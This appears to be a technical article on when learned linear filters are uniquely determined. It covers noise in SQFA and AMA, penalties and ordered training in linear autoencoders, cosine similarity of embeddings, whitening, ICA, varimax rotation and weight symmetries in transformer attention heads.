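With input noise of σ² = 1 in the running example, every pair of independent filters in the plane of e₁ and e₂ scores 1.030. Using e₁ twice scores 0.916, the same as using it once, because both copies carry the same noise. Input noise can still change which subspace is best, since it hides low-variance directions just as feature noise does, but it can't determine which particular filters to use within that subspace.

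The model of human vision in *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* (Burge and Geisler, 2015) simulates how photoreceptors respond to moving natural images and adds white noise to their signals before applying any filters. This input noise matches the limits of human contrast sensitivity, so the learned filters cannot depend on patterns too faint for people to see. Herrera-Esposito and Burge use the same speed task with feature noise of σ² = 0.001, chosen to match this earlier work.

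### The best filters can be mixtures

Feature noise selects particular filters in the running example. With σ² = 0.01, the best pair is close to 0.58e₁ + 0.81e₂ and 0.58e₁ − 0.81e₂, which scores 1.937. These filters look like mixtures of e₁ and e₂, the two directions that separate the classes, rather than either direction alone.

Mixtures do better because they have the effect of lengthening e₂, which the length constraint prevents us from doing directly. Adding the two filters' outputs and dividing by √2 gives the output of 0.82e₁, with noise of variance σ². Subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives the output of 1.15e₂, with noise of the same variance. The noise in the two results is uncorrelated, so the mixtures are equivalent to a bank of the filters 0.82e₁ and 1.15e₂. The longer filter along e₂ helps because noise does more damage there, where class 1 has little variance.

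Noise therefore favours high-variance directions in the choice of subspace, but within that subspace the best filter bank responds more strongly to the direction that noise damages most.

The best pair stays close to these mixtures even when the noise is very weak. As σ² approaches zero, the weights approach 0.577 and 0.816 rather than 1 and 0, but the pair's advantage over other pairs shrinks to zero. For weak noise, it beats e₁ and e₂ by about 0.27σ², so at σ² = 10⁻⁶ the gap is smaller than the change at which SQFA stops searching. SQFA may therefore stop before it finds the best pair, even though the noise determines that pair in theory.

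The selected filters also depend on σ². With σ² = 0.5, the best pair of the form ae₁ ± be₂ is close to 0.72e₁ ± 0.70e₂. Both pairs span the same plane and give the same accuracy with a classifier that is invariant to mixing. The generalized eigenvector convention used earlier gave e₁ and e₂ from this plane. So the two rules give different filters for the same data, though each would give the same filters in every run.

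### Strong noise can change the subspace

The table shows the score of four pairs of filters at three levels of feature noise.

| Filters | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 1.935 | 1.744 | 1.030 |
| e₁ and (e₁ + e₂)/√2 | 1.897 | 1.576 | 1.012 |
| 0.58e₁ + 0.81e₂ and 0.58e₁ − 0.81e₂ | 1.937 | 1.755 | 0.968 |
| e₁ and e₁ | 1.383 | 1.350 | 1.099 |

With σ² = 1, using e₁ twice gives the highest score in the table. The second copy adds no new information about the input, but its noise is independent, so averaging the two outputs halves the noise variance. This raises the ratio between the classes from 2.5 to (4 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 3, and ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Using e₂ instead of the second copy would add less because noise hides most of the difference between the classes in that direction. Two copies of e₁ begin to score higher than the best pair of the form ae₁ ± be₂ when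 σ² reaches about 0.75. The filters then span only a line, so the noise has changed the subspace as well as the filters within it.

Herrera-Esposito and Burge observed this redundancy in a variant called SQFA-J, which maximises the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the speed task, SQFA-J learned roughly the same pair of filters several times. Its accuracy rose only from 58.7% with two filters to 69.9% with eight, while standard SQFA's rose from 58.1% to 89.3%. They attribute the repetition to the noise term, which led the search to reduce the effect of noise on one pair of features instead of finding new ones.

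A short calculation suggests why the Jeffreys divergence is prone to this. For classes with mean zero, it is half the sum of λ + 1/λ − 2 over the generalized eigenvalues λ, so it grows in proportion to large ratios, while SQFA uses their logarithms. Suppose one direction has a ratio of 100 and noise accounts for nearly all the variance in the denominator. A second copy of the filter then raises the ratio to about 200 and the Jeffreys divergence from 49 to 99, slightly more than the 98 reached by adding a new direction with a ratio of 100. The affine-invariant distance rises from 4.61 to only 5.30 with the second copy, but to 6.51 with the new direction.

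### The rotations that remain

Feature noise doesn't remove all of the freedom to mix filters. If Q is orthogonal, QᵀQ = I, and the feature matrix of FQ is

QᵀFᵀΦF Q + σ²I = Qᵀ(FᵀΦF + σ²I)Q.

This has the form the invariance proof requires, so FQ and F have the same score. The result also holds for classes with different means, because Q leaves the constant feature in Ω unchanged. Isotropic noise has the same variance in every direction, so rotating the features can't change how much the noise obscures them.

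The only remaining restriction is that SQFA requires each filter to have length 1, and a rotation of the features can make some filters longer and others shorter. With two filters, rotating by an angle θ gives f₁cos θ + f₂sin θ as one of the new filters, and its squared length is 1 + sin(2θ)·f₁ᵀf₂. Unless the filters are perpendicular, this equals 1 only when θ is a multiple of 90°, which only swaps the filters or changes their signs. In the running example with σ² = 0.01, the best pair has f₁ᵀf₂ ≈ −0.33, so no other rotation is allowed.

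With more filters, the length constraint is too weak to rule out every rotation. Rotations of m features have m(m − 1)/2 free parameters. Keeping each filter at length 1 imposes m conditions, but a rotation never changes the sum of the squared lengths, so one of these conditions always follows from the others. That leaves m − 1 conditions, and generally a family of equally good banks with

m(m − 1)/2 − (m − 1) = (m − 1)(m − 2)/2

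free parameters.

| Filters | Parameters of a rotation | Conditions from lengths | Parameters left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 105 |

This count assumes that the gains along the principal axes of the filter bank are unequal. The gain along a direction is the sum of the squared outputs of all the filters for an input of length 1 in that direction. If the gains along the principal axes are all equal, the filters are orthonormal, and every rotation keeps their lengths at 1. All the parameters of a rotation then remain free, including the single parameter when there are two filters. Requiring orthonormal filters would therefore make SQFA's filters less unique.

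An example with three filters shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that class 2 has covariance diag(36, 9, 4) and class 1 has four times as much variance in every direction. As the noise becomes weak, the best bank approaches gains of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the three coordinates, in inverse proportion to the standard deviations 6, 3 and 2 of class 2. These three filters achieve this:

(0.5, 0, 0.87), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, −0.87).

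The first two are perpendicular, so we can rotate them within their plane by any angle without changing their lengths. At 45°, the bank becomes

(0.35, 0.71, 0.61), (0.35, −0.71, 0.61) and (0.5, 0, −0.87).

The second filter previously used only the second coordinate, but now two filters combine all three. The gains, the span and the score are unchanged, so they give a search from random starting points no basis for favoring either bank or any of the banks between them.

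### How consistent are the learned filters?

Herrera-Esposito and Burge state that filters learned without regularization vary considerably between starting points, but "become consistent" with the noise term. The calculation above supports this for two filters that are not perpendicular, as long as the search finds the best solution. But for three or more filters learned together, it implies that a continuous family of filter banks usually has exactly the same score.

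Their experiments don't settle the question, because they report how much accuracy varies between runs but not how similar the filters are. Accuracy is measured mainly with QDA, which is invariant to mixing the filters, so ten runs could reach the same accuracy with ten different sets of filters. A direct test would match each filter to the most similar one from another run and report their cosine similarity, along with the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the two sets of filters.

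The starting point can also make filters look more reproducible than they are. The SQFA digit tutorial starts its nine filters from the principal components of the images. Running the program again from the same starting point should return nearly the same filters, even though 28 parameters are free by the count above. Because that agreement would come from the starting point, it would not be evidence that the data determine the filters.

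Learning the filters in pairs avoids the leftover freedom. Herrera-Esposito and Burge describe a procedure that learns two filters, fixes them, learns two more, and so on. A map that leaves the fixed filters unchanged can only rotate the new pair, and the length constraint fixes the angle of rotation unless the two new filters are perpendicular. Otherwise, each pair is unique up to order and sign, apart from ties between different solutions. They give other reasons for the procedure. It orders the pairs by how well they separate the classes, and it produces filters that are easier to interpret.

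Learning the filters one pair at a time also changes the objective, because the first pair has to be the best pair on its own. The best four filters learned together may span a different subspace from two pairs learned one after the other.

### What the experiments show

Besides the house numbers and handwritten digits, Herrera-Esposito and Burge tested SQFA on two other data sets. One consists of short videos of natural textures moving at 41 speeds, with 450 numbers per video. The other contains recordings from 70 to 142 neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys viewing striped patterns at eight orientations.

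The table gives the QDA accuracy with eight filters. LDA can't learn eight filters for the neural data because there are only eight classes.

| Data | Classes | SQFA | LDA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 10 | 68.1% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 89.7% | 90.1% | 86.5% |
| Speed of motion | 41 | 89.3% | 28.1% | 75.1% |
| Neural recordings | 8 | 96.0% | – | 96.4% |

SQFA has its largest advantage over LDA when the classes differ mainly in their covariances. In the speed task, for example, the average video is nearly the same at every speed, so there is little difference between class means for LDA to use. On the handwritten digits, where the class means are informative, LDA does slightly better than SQFA. These results are evidence about the subspaces the methods find, not about individual filters.

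As with standard SQFA, the accuracy of most variants depended little on the starting point. One exception was the variant that maximises the Bhattacharyya distance. With two filters on the speed task, the 10th and 90th percentiles of its accuracy across starting points were 50.2 percentage points apart, so a noise term doesn't guarantee that the search will find the best subspace.

For the digits and the neural recordings, Herrera-Esposito and Burge chose σ² by comparing accuracy on held-out data across several values. Accuracy was good over a wide range. The variant that uses the Hellinger distance was the most robust, with similar accuracy over at least a tenfold range of σ². This is useful for classification, but it means that accuracy provides little guidance about which σ² to use when the aim is to interpret the filters.

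The filters that resemble motion-sensitive receptive fields come from the speed task. Standard SQFA, its mean-zero version and the variants based on the Hellinger and Bhattacharyya distances all learned such filters, which cover a range of spatial and temporal frequencies. PCA, LDA and the other methods did not, except for AMA-Gauss, which was designed for such tasks. Herrera-Esposito and Burge learned the SQFA filters in pairs for these pictures, so the leftover rotations are probably not a concern. But the resemblance still depends on the noise term, the length constraint and the videos.

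### Noise as a model of neurons

AMA-Gauss is a version of Accuracy Maximization Analysis (AMA), which Geisler, Najemnik and Ing introduced in 2009. AMA also learns filters of length 1 with noise on their outputs, but its noise has a scientific purpose, which is to represent the variability of real neurons. AMA searches for the filters that let an ideal decoder estimate a property of a stimulus, such as its speed, as accurately as possible from the noisy outputs.

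Burge and Jaini (2017), in *Accuracy Maximization Analysis for Sensory-Perceptual Tasks*, use noise whose variance increases with the strength of a filter's response. The variance is α|r| + σ₀², where r is the filter's average response to a stimulus. They set α to 1.36 and the baseline σ₀² to 0.23, which are realistic values for neurons in early visual cortex. SQFA uses noise with constant variance, which corresponds to α = 0.

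Noise that grows with the response removes the freedom to rotate the filters. In the four-pixel example, a rotation turned the features (12, 4) into (10.4, −7.2). Suppose the noise variance equals the size of the response. Rotating the noisy features gives noise variances of 6.88 and 9.12 and a covariance of −3.84. If we instead rotate the filters and then add noise, the variances are 10.4 and 7.2 and the covariance is zero. The two filter banks therefore obscure the image differently, even though they are related by a rotation.

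Burge and Jaini tested the effect of rotation on the estimation of binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes that helps us see depth. They used 7,600 pairs of natural images with 19 levels of disparity. The two best filters were at an angle of 103° to each other. Burge and Jaini then turned both filters together within their plane, keeping this angle fixed, and computed the cost at each step:

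- With noise that grew with the response, the cost was lowest for the original filters and rose at every other angle except 180°, which only reverses the sign of both filters.
- With constant noise and perpendicular filters, the cost was the same at every angle.
- With constant noise and filters that were not perpendicular, the cost changed with the angle.

The results for constant noise agree with the calculations for SQFA. Turning a perpendicular pair of filters within their plane is the same as rotating their features, which leaves the score unchanged when the noise is constant. If the filters are not perpendicular, turning them changes the direction in which their gain is highest, so the score can change.

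Burge and Jaini also found that response-dependent noise, which is larger for stronger responses, led to a lower value of the cost function than constant noise of the same average variance. In this task, images with the same disparity produce a wide spread of responses, and the orientation of that spread differs between disparities. Response-dependent noise can line up with each spread, so it mostly causes confusion between images with the same disparity, which doesn't harm the disparity estimates. Constant noise has the same shape everywhere, so it can't follow these changes in orientation.

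Burge and Jaini also measured how much the filters change with the noise level. Filters learned with a tenth of the original noise variance had a correlation of 0.99 with the original filters. The correlation was 0.98 with three times the variance and 0.90 with ten times. This is better evidence about individual filters than SQFA's accuracy results, although it concerns two filters on one task, and Burge and Jaini varied the noise level rather than the starting point. They report that different starting points tend to give equivalent filters, but they don't give a figure.

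*Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* (Jaini and Burge, 2017) introduced AMA-Gauss, a faster version of AMA for tasks in which each class's filter outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. When Herrera-Esposito and Burge compared it with SQFA, they gave it constant noise with the same σ². An ideal decoder can undo any rotation of features with constant isotropic noise, so when this version learns three or more filters together, it leaves the same rotations undetermined as SQFA does. Herrera-Esposito and Burge learned its filters in pairs too.

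Burge and Jaini suggest that a noise model could help neuroscientists identify the inputs to a neuron. Common models describe a neuron's response with several filters but assume the filters have no noise of their own, so the data determine only the subspace the filters span. Adding noise to each filter might make it possible to recover the individual filters, which could correspond to the cells that provide the neuron's input. Burge and Jaini present this as speculation and propose testing it with simultaneous recordings from a neuron and its inputs. The noise model would have to be accurate, because a wrong one could also lead to a unique set of filters.

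## Other ways of singling out one set of filters

Adding noise is one way to select particular filters from a subspace. Other methods penalise large weights, train the filters in a fixed order, or search for statistically independent features. The linear autoencoder is useful for comparing weight penalties with ordered training, because we can write down its solutions exactly.

### The linear autoencoder

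An autoencoder learns to reproduce its inputs from a small number of features. In the linear version, an encoder W₁ computes the k features W₁x, and a decoder W₂ turns them into the reconstruction W₂W₁x. The rows of W₁ are the filters, so W₁ = Fᵀ. If the columns of X are the mean-centred inputs, training minimises ‖X − W₂W₁X‖², the sum of squared errors.

This loss depends only on the product W₂W₁. Replacing W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹ does not change the product for any invertible G, because G⁻¹G = I. The best product projects the data onto the span of the top k principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The loss therefore determines that subspace, but any linearly independent filters that span it do equally well.

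In 2018, Plaut published a theorem and an experiment that seemed to contradict this, because the individual principal directions appeared in the decoder of a trained linear autoencoder. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019), Kunin, Bloom and colleagues traced the result to an L2 penalty on the weights, λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), which Plaut's code added to the loss. This penalty is so common that it is easy to overlook. Plaut retracted the theorem, and Kunin and colleagues proved that autoencoders trained with the penalty do learn the principal directions.

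The simplest case has one input coordinate, one filter weight w₁ and one decoder weight w₂. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 4. Without a penalty, every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is optimal, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With λ = 1, the large weight in (10, 0.1) incurs a large penalty, and the only optimal pairs are (0.87, 0.87) and (−0.87, −0.87).

With more filters, the penalty still determines the filters only up to a rotation, as with constant feature noise. An orthogonal map Q doesn't change the sum of the squared weights in either matrix, so QW₁ and W₂Qᵀ have the same penalty as W₁ and W₂. Kunin and colleagues prove that orthogonal maps are the only freedom left, and that the decoder at the optimum is the transpose of the encoder.

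For example, suppose the data have three uncorrelated coordinates with sums of squares 4, 1 and 1/4, and let λ = 1/2. The best two filters can point along the first two coordinates. Each has length √(1 − λ/σ²), where σ² is the sum of squares along its direction, so the filters are (0.94, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0). Mixing them with a 45° rotation gives (0.66, 0.5, 0) and (0.66, −0.5, 0), which have exactly the same loss.

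A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the decoder undoes the rotation by splitting the decoder into perpendicular directions and their singular values. For either pair of filters, it returns the directions e₁ and e₂ with singular values 0.94 and 0.71. This works only if the values of σ² differ, since directions with equal singular values cannot be distinguished. The penalty also suppresses any direction whose σ² is below λ, so a third filter would not recover the third coordinate here.

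Kunin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, using nine features. The singular vectors of the decoder matched the principal directions, up to sign, only when they penalised the two matrices separately.

The principal directions come from the covariance of the data, so anyone can compute them without an autoencoder. But the penalty makes them visible in the decoder.

### Unequal penalties

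*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) removes the rotation as well by giving each filter its own penalty, λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. The direction with the most variance needs the largest weights, so the loss is lowest when the filter with the smallest penalty represents that direction. If every penalty is smaller than the variance along the k-th principal direction, the best filters are the principal directions in order, up to sign. Finding them doesn't require an SVD, and every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum.

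In the three-coordinate example, penalties of 0.4 and 0.6 give the filters (0.95, 0, 0) and (0, 0.63, 0). Their loss is 1.60, excluding the error on the third coordinate, which is the same throughout. Rotating the filters by 45° raises the loss only to 1.70, whereas halving all the weights raises it to 3.51.

The loss is therefore shaped like a narrow curved valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the best rotation. Gradient descent soon finds the right subspace but then takes a long time to rotate the filters into position. Bao and colleagues quantify this with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature at the minimum, and derive a lower bound on it that holds even for the best choice of penalties. Gradient descent slows down as the condition number grows. For k filters, if the k largest variances are k, k − 1, …, 1, the bound is 583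 when k is 10 and 6,173 when k is 20.

Bao and colleagues ran one experiment on synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions. When the autoencoders with unequal penalties had many filters, the filters did not get reasonably close to the principal directions within 50,000 passes through the data. The reconstruction error levels off long before the filters are aligned. If training stops at that point, the filters will still depend on the starting weights, even though the optimum is unique up to sign.

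### Training the filters in order

Another approach requires the first filter to work well alone, the first two to work well together, and so on. Rippel and colleagues introduced one such method, nested dropout, in 2014. At each training step, it picks a random number b and switches off every feature after the b-th.

To see why this works, let fᵢ be the i-th filter, vᵢ its column in the decoder and uᵢ the i-th principal direction. The best reconstruction from one feature requires v₁f₁ᵀ = u₁u₁ᵀ, and the best from two requires v₁f₁ᵀ + v₂f₂ᵀ = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves v₂f₂ᵀ = u₂u₂ᵀ, so f₂ must be a multiple of u₂. The same step applies to every later filter. Only the sign and length of each filter remain undetermined, since multiplying a filter by any nonzero number and dividing its decoder column by the same number leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

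Nested dropout is also slow. Bao and colleagues show that, for a version that averages over b instead of drawing it at random, the condition number grows at least as fast as the square of the number of filters.

A faster method adds a small rotation to every update. The rotation turns the filters and the decoder together, so it doesn't affect the reconstruction. The complete update is not the gradient of any loss function. The reconstruction loss still allows every invertible map, and the update rule alone picks out the principal directions.

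*The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) applies the idea of ordering to networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. Under ordinary training, such a network learns the principal components one after another, and its error falls in steps. But at each step the neurons hold a rotation of the components learned so far, so no neuron corresponds to a particular component. The modified training updates each neuron using the error of the reconstruction from only that neuron and the ones before it.

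Both kinds of training reached the same final error. Refinetti and Goldt then trained networks with 64 neurons on pictures of clothing and rebuilt one picture using only the first five neurons. The result was close to the original after the modified training, but mixed traces of trousers with a sweatshirt after ordinary training.

Ordering the filters is useful for anyone who wants to keep only the first few features. The method puts the filters that are best at reconstruction first. Training SQFA in pairs instead orders them by class separation, which can give a different order on the same data.

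### Why the form of the penalty matters

If the penalty applies to the product W₂W₁ instead of the separate matrices, both the loss and the penalty depend only on the product, so every invertible G is allowed again. In the one-weight example with λ = 1, the optimal pairs are all those with w₁w₂ = 0.8.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows how this can affect cosine similarity, a widely used measure. Recommender systems often start from a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. Matrix factorization approximates X by XABᵀ. Each row of XA is a short list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes a user, and each row of B is an embedding that describes an item. A user's predicted interest in an item is the inner product of their embeddings. To judge whether two items are alike, analysts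 often compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is the inner product divided by the product of their lengths.

Suppose training minimises ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖². For any invertible diagonal matrix D, replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹ leaves ABᵀ unchanged, and therefore the objective too. But this replacement stretches the item embeddings by different amounts along different coordinates, which changes the angles between them.

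For example, two items might have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user (3, 1). The predictions are then 4 and 2, and the cosine similarity of the items is 0. If we double the first coordinate of both items and halve the user's, the items become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a similarity of 0.6. If we instead double the second coordinate of both items and halve the user's, the similarity is −0.6. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the data whether the items are similar, unrelated or opposite.

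Steck and colleagues give a more extreme case. The optimal product has the form VSVᵀ, where S is diagonal and the columns of V are the principal directions. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, V is a square orthogonal matrix. One allowed choice is then A = VS and B = V, which makes the item similarities VVᵀ = I, so every item is similar only to itself.

The alternative is to penalise the two sets of embeddings separately, with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²). Let a and b be the sums of squares in one column of XA and the matching column of B. Multiplying the first column by d and dividing the second by d changes their contribution to the penalty from a + b to ad² + b/d². This has a single minimum over positive d, at d⁴ = b/a, which fixes the scale of each coordinate. Rotations are still allowed, but they don't change the cosine similarities, which are therefore unique.

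The separate penalties make the similarities unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these similarities best match meaning. They also cite evidence that models trained with the product penalty predict held-out data better, so switching to the separate penalties may reduce accuracy. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable rescalings of one solution gave very different similarities, and the separate penalties gave another pattern. One remedy they suggest is to compare users by their rows of XABᵀ, which do not depend on D.

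Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, blames the training objective rather than the cosine and recommends holding every item embedding at length 1 during training. Normalising after training doesn't undo the changes D has made to the angles. The constraint usually rules out rescaling, but Bouhsine's proof that it always does has a gap. For example, the items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a similarity of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the similarity to 0.5.

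A larger and more varied set of items rules out such cases. General invertible maps are harder to rule out than rescaling, because fixing the lengths of k-dimensional embeddings leaves only rotations if there are at least k(k + 1)/2 items. The simulation by Steck and colleagues used 50-dimensional embeddings, which require at least 1,275 items, but it had only 1,000.

### Whitening

We can limit the freedom more directly by requiring the features to be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. This is called whitening, and many analyses begin with it. Mixing whitened features by G changes their covariance from I to GᵀG, which equals I only if G is orthogonal. So whitened features can still be rotated or reflected, however much data we have.

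Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, describe five common ways to choose that rotation. Three of them give very different filters for two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 5, that have a covariance of 4:

| Method | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| PCA whitening | (0.24, 0.24) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| ZCA whitening | (0.67, −0.33) | (−0.33, 0.67) |
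| Cholesky whitening | (0.75, −0.60) | (0, 0.45) |

PCA whitening gives one filter that averages the two pixels and one that takes their difference. Each ZCA filter emphasises one pixel and subtracts part of its neighbour, while the second Cholesky filter uses only one pixel. All three pairs of filters produce perfectly whitened features.

Kessy and colleagues show that each method is best by some criterion. ZCA whitening keeps the features as close as possible to the original inputs, and PCA whitening puts as much of the original variation as possible into the first features. Kessy and colleagues recommend the remaining two methods, which apply these criteria after rescaling every input to variance 1, because their results don't depend on the units of measurement. The analyst chooses between the criteria to suit a purpose, so it would be a mistake to read the contrast between neighbours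 in the ZCA filters as a discovery about the images.

### Independent component analysis

Whitening uses all the information in the covariance matrix, so fixing the rotation from the data requires information beyond covariances. Independent component analysis (ICA) gets this information by making the stronger assumption that the data are linear mixtures of statistically independent hidden sources, meaning that knowing one source gives no information about the others. A typical example is several microphones recording several speakers at once.

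Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Let s₁ and s₂ be two independent coin flips, each +1 or −1. Rotating them by 45° gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so they meet the whitening condition just as the originals do. But they are dependent, because whenever one of them is ±√2, the other is 0. Only the original pair, up to order and sign, is independent.

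*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states the general theorem that if at most one source is Gaussian, an orthogonal map that keeps the components independent can only reorder them and change their signs. ICA can therefore whiten the data and then search for the rotation that makes the features independent.

This search fails when more than one source is Gaussian. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the pair leaves the distribution unchanged. The rotated features are just as independent as the originals, and no amount of data can show which pair is the original. A single Gaussian source causes no problem because there is no second one to mix it with. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states that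 having at most one Gaussian source is necessary as well as sufficient for the search to succeed when there are as many measurements as sources.

One way to find the rotation is to measure how far each feature is from Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, analyses a search based on excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −2 for a fair coin flip and positive for many variables that are usually near zero but sometimes large. If a feature is a weighted sum of independent sources with variance 1, and the squared weights add up to 1, its excess kurtosis is

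w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + …,

where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of source i. For the two coin flips, it is −2 when the feature is one of the sources and −1 at 45°. Mixing pulls the value towards zero, so the features with the most extreme kurtosis are unmixed. If all the sources are Gaussian, every term is zero and the search has nothing to go on.

The search can also fail even when the theorem guarantees a unique answer. Forré describes a variable that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise a or −a with equal probability. It is far from Gaussian, but its excess kurtosis is 0. A program that relies on kurtosis would miss the rotation for sources of this kind, even though the data determine it.

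ICA's filters are more likely than those chosen by the earlier methods to reflect structure in the data, because ICA's assumption can be tested against the data. If the features remain dependent at the best rotation, no linear mixture of independent sources fits. The program will still return that rotation, and may return the same one in every run, so it is worth checking that the features are independent before interpreting the filters.

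### Factor rotation and varimax

Psychologists faced the same problem decades before ICA. Factor analysis explains many measurements, such as students' answers to exam questions, with a few hidden factors, such as verbal and mathematical ability. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation of them fits the data equally well. Many statisticians concluded that individual factors mean nothing, but psychologists kept rotating them because the rotated factors were easier to interpret.

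In the 1930s and 1940s, Thurstone argued for rotations with "simple structure", in which most entries of the factor matrix are near zero. He plotted pairs of factors against each other, looked for two streaks of points through the origin, and lined them up with the axes by hand. Kaiser's varimax method of 1958 automated the search. For uncorrelated factors scaled to the same variance, it picks the rotation that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the factor values. Rotating the axes so that a person's values change from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) raises that person's contribution to the sum from 2 to 4. Varimax therefore favours axes on which each person has one large value and the rest near zero.

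*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) argues that the psychologists were right under conditions they had been checking informally. It proves that varimax recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and have positive excess kurtosis. It also proves that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has positive excess kurtosis. Thurstone's streaks are therefore evidence that the factors are not Gaussian and that the data determine the rotation.

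*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) gives a formula for the expected varimax score when k independent factors have the same excess kurtosis κ. The expected score is 3k + κΣaᵢⱼ⁴, where aᵢⱼ are the entries of the rotation between the true factors and the candidates. The sum of fourth powers is largest when the rotation does not mix the factors, so the true factors have the highest expected score if κ is positive, and all rotations have the same expected score if κ is zero.

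If κ is negative, the varimax score is highest when the factors are mixed most thoroughly. For the two coin flips, the true factors score 2 and the 45° mixtures score 4. Varimax would return the mixtures from any large sample, and they would even look simple, because one of the two values is always zero.

Rohe and Zeng applied varimax to the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. They computed 50 principal components, discarded 12 that a few articles dominated, and kept the first eight of the rest. Plots of these components showed clear streaks at odd angles, and varimax lined them up with the axes. The theory requires streaks like these, but they don't establish that the eight factors are independent.

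Varimax also needs enough data. Han and Zhang prove that the number of observations must grow roughly as the square of the number of factors. With fewer observations, a rotation that fits chance patterns in the sample can score higher than the true rotation, even when all of varimax's assumptions hold.

### What each device assumes and leaves open

| Device | Assumes | Leaves open | What selects the filters |
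|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the product | nothing about individual filters | any invertible map | nothing, so the starting point or a convention decides |
| Equal penalties on both matrices | distinct variances, if an SVD follows | rotations | the penalty and the SVD, which pick out principal directions of the data |
| Unequal penalties | distinct variances, small penalties and long training | signs | the penalties, which order the principal directions |
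| Nested dropout | distinct variances and long training | signs and lengths | the rule that earlier features must work alone |
| Whitening | an invertible covariance matrix | rotations | the analyst's criterion, such as ZCA or PCA |
| ICA | independent sources, at most one Gaussian | order, sign and scale | the data, if the assumption holds |
| Varimax | independent factors with positive excess kurtosis | order and sign | the data, if the assumption holds, and otherwise the criterion |

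## The same freedom inside neural networks

The linear autoencoder is a small neural network in which one matrix of filters feeds directly into another. Larger networks stack many matrices with other operations between them, such as a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each operation limits how freely we can mix the filters before it. If mixing the features before the operation has the same effect as applying some matrix after it, we can adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change, and the network's output stays the same for every input.

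### Linear maps and attention heads

If a network applies W₂ directly to the outputs of W₁, then W₂ can undo any invertible mixing of those outputs, as in the autoencoder.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain two such pairs of matrices in every attention head. A head moves information between positions in a text. From the vector x at one position it computes a query q = W_Q x, and from the vector y at another position a key k = W_K y. The inner product qᵀk, called the attention score, controls how much information flows from the second position to the first. For any invertible G,

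(Gq)ᵀ(G⁻ᵀk) = qᵀGᵀG⁻ᵀk = qᵀk,

so replacing W_Q by GW_Q and W_K by G⁻ᵀW_K changes no attention score. For example, q = (2, 1) and k = (3, 1) have a score of 7. If G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), they become (3, 1) and (3, −2), and the score is still 7. The scores depend only on the product W_QᵀW_K, so a single coordinate of a query has no meaning of its own.

An exception arises when a position encoding acts between the queries and the keys. Many language models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The score becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two positions and turns each pair of coordinates at a different rate. After the change of weights, the score is qᵀGᵀRG⁻ᵀk, which equals the original for all q and k only if GᵀR = RGᵀ. If R is a quarter turn anticlockwise, the score in the example is 1 before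 the change and 9 after it.

If every pair turns at a different speed, the only matrices G that work at all distances rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the free parameters from 4,096 to 64. Older models such as GPT-2 add position information to x before computing the queries and keys, so G can still be any invertible matrix.

The second pair of matrices in a head, W_V and W_O, produces the head's output. The head averages the vectors W_V y over positions, using weights computed from the scores, and multiplies the result by W_O. Averaging is linear, so we can replace W_V by GW_V and W_O by W_O G⁻¹ for any invertible G without changing the output. Rotary encodings don't affect this pair.

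### Elementwise nonlinearities

A transformer also has feedforward layers, which multiply their input by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result separately, and then multiply by a second matrix. The coordinates the function acts on are called neurons. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

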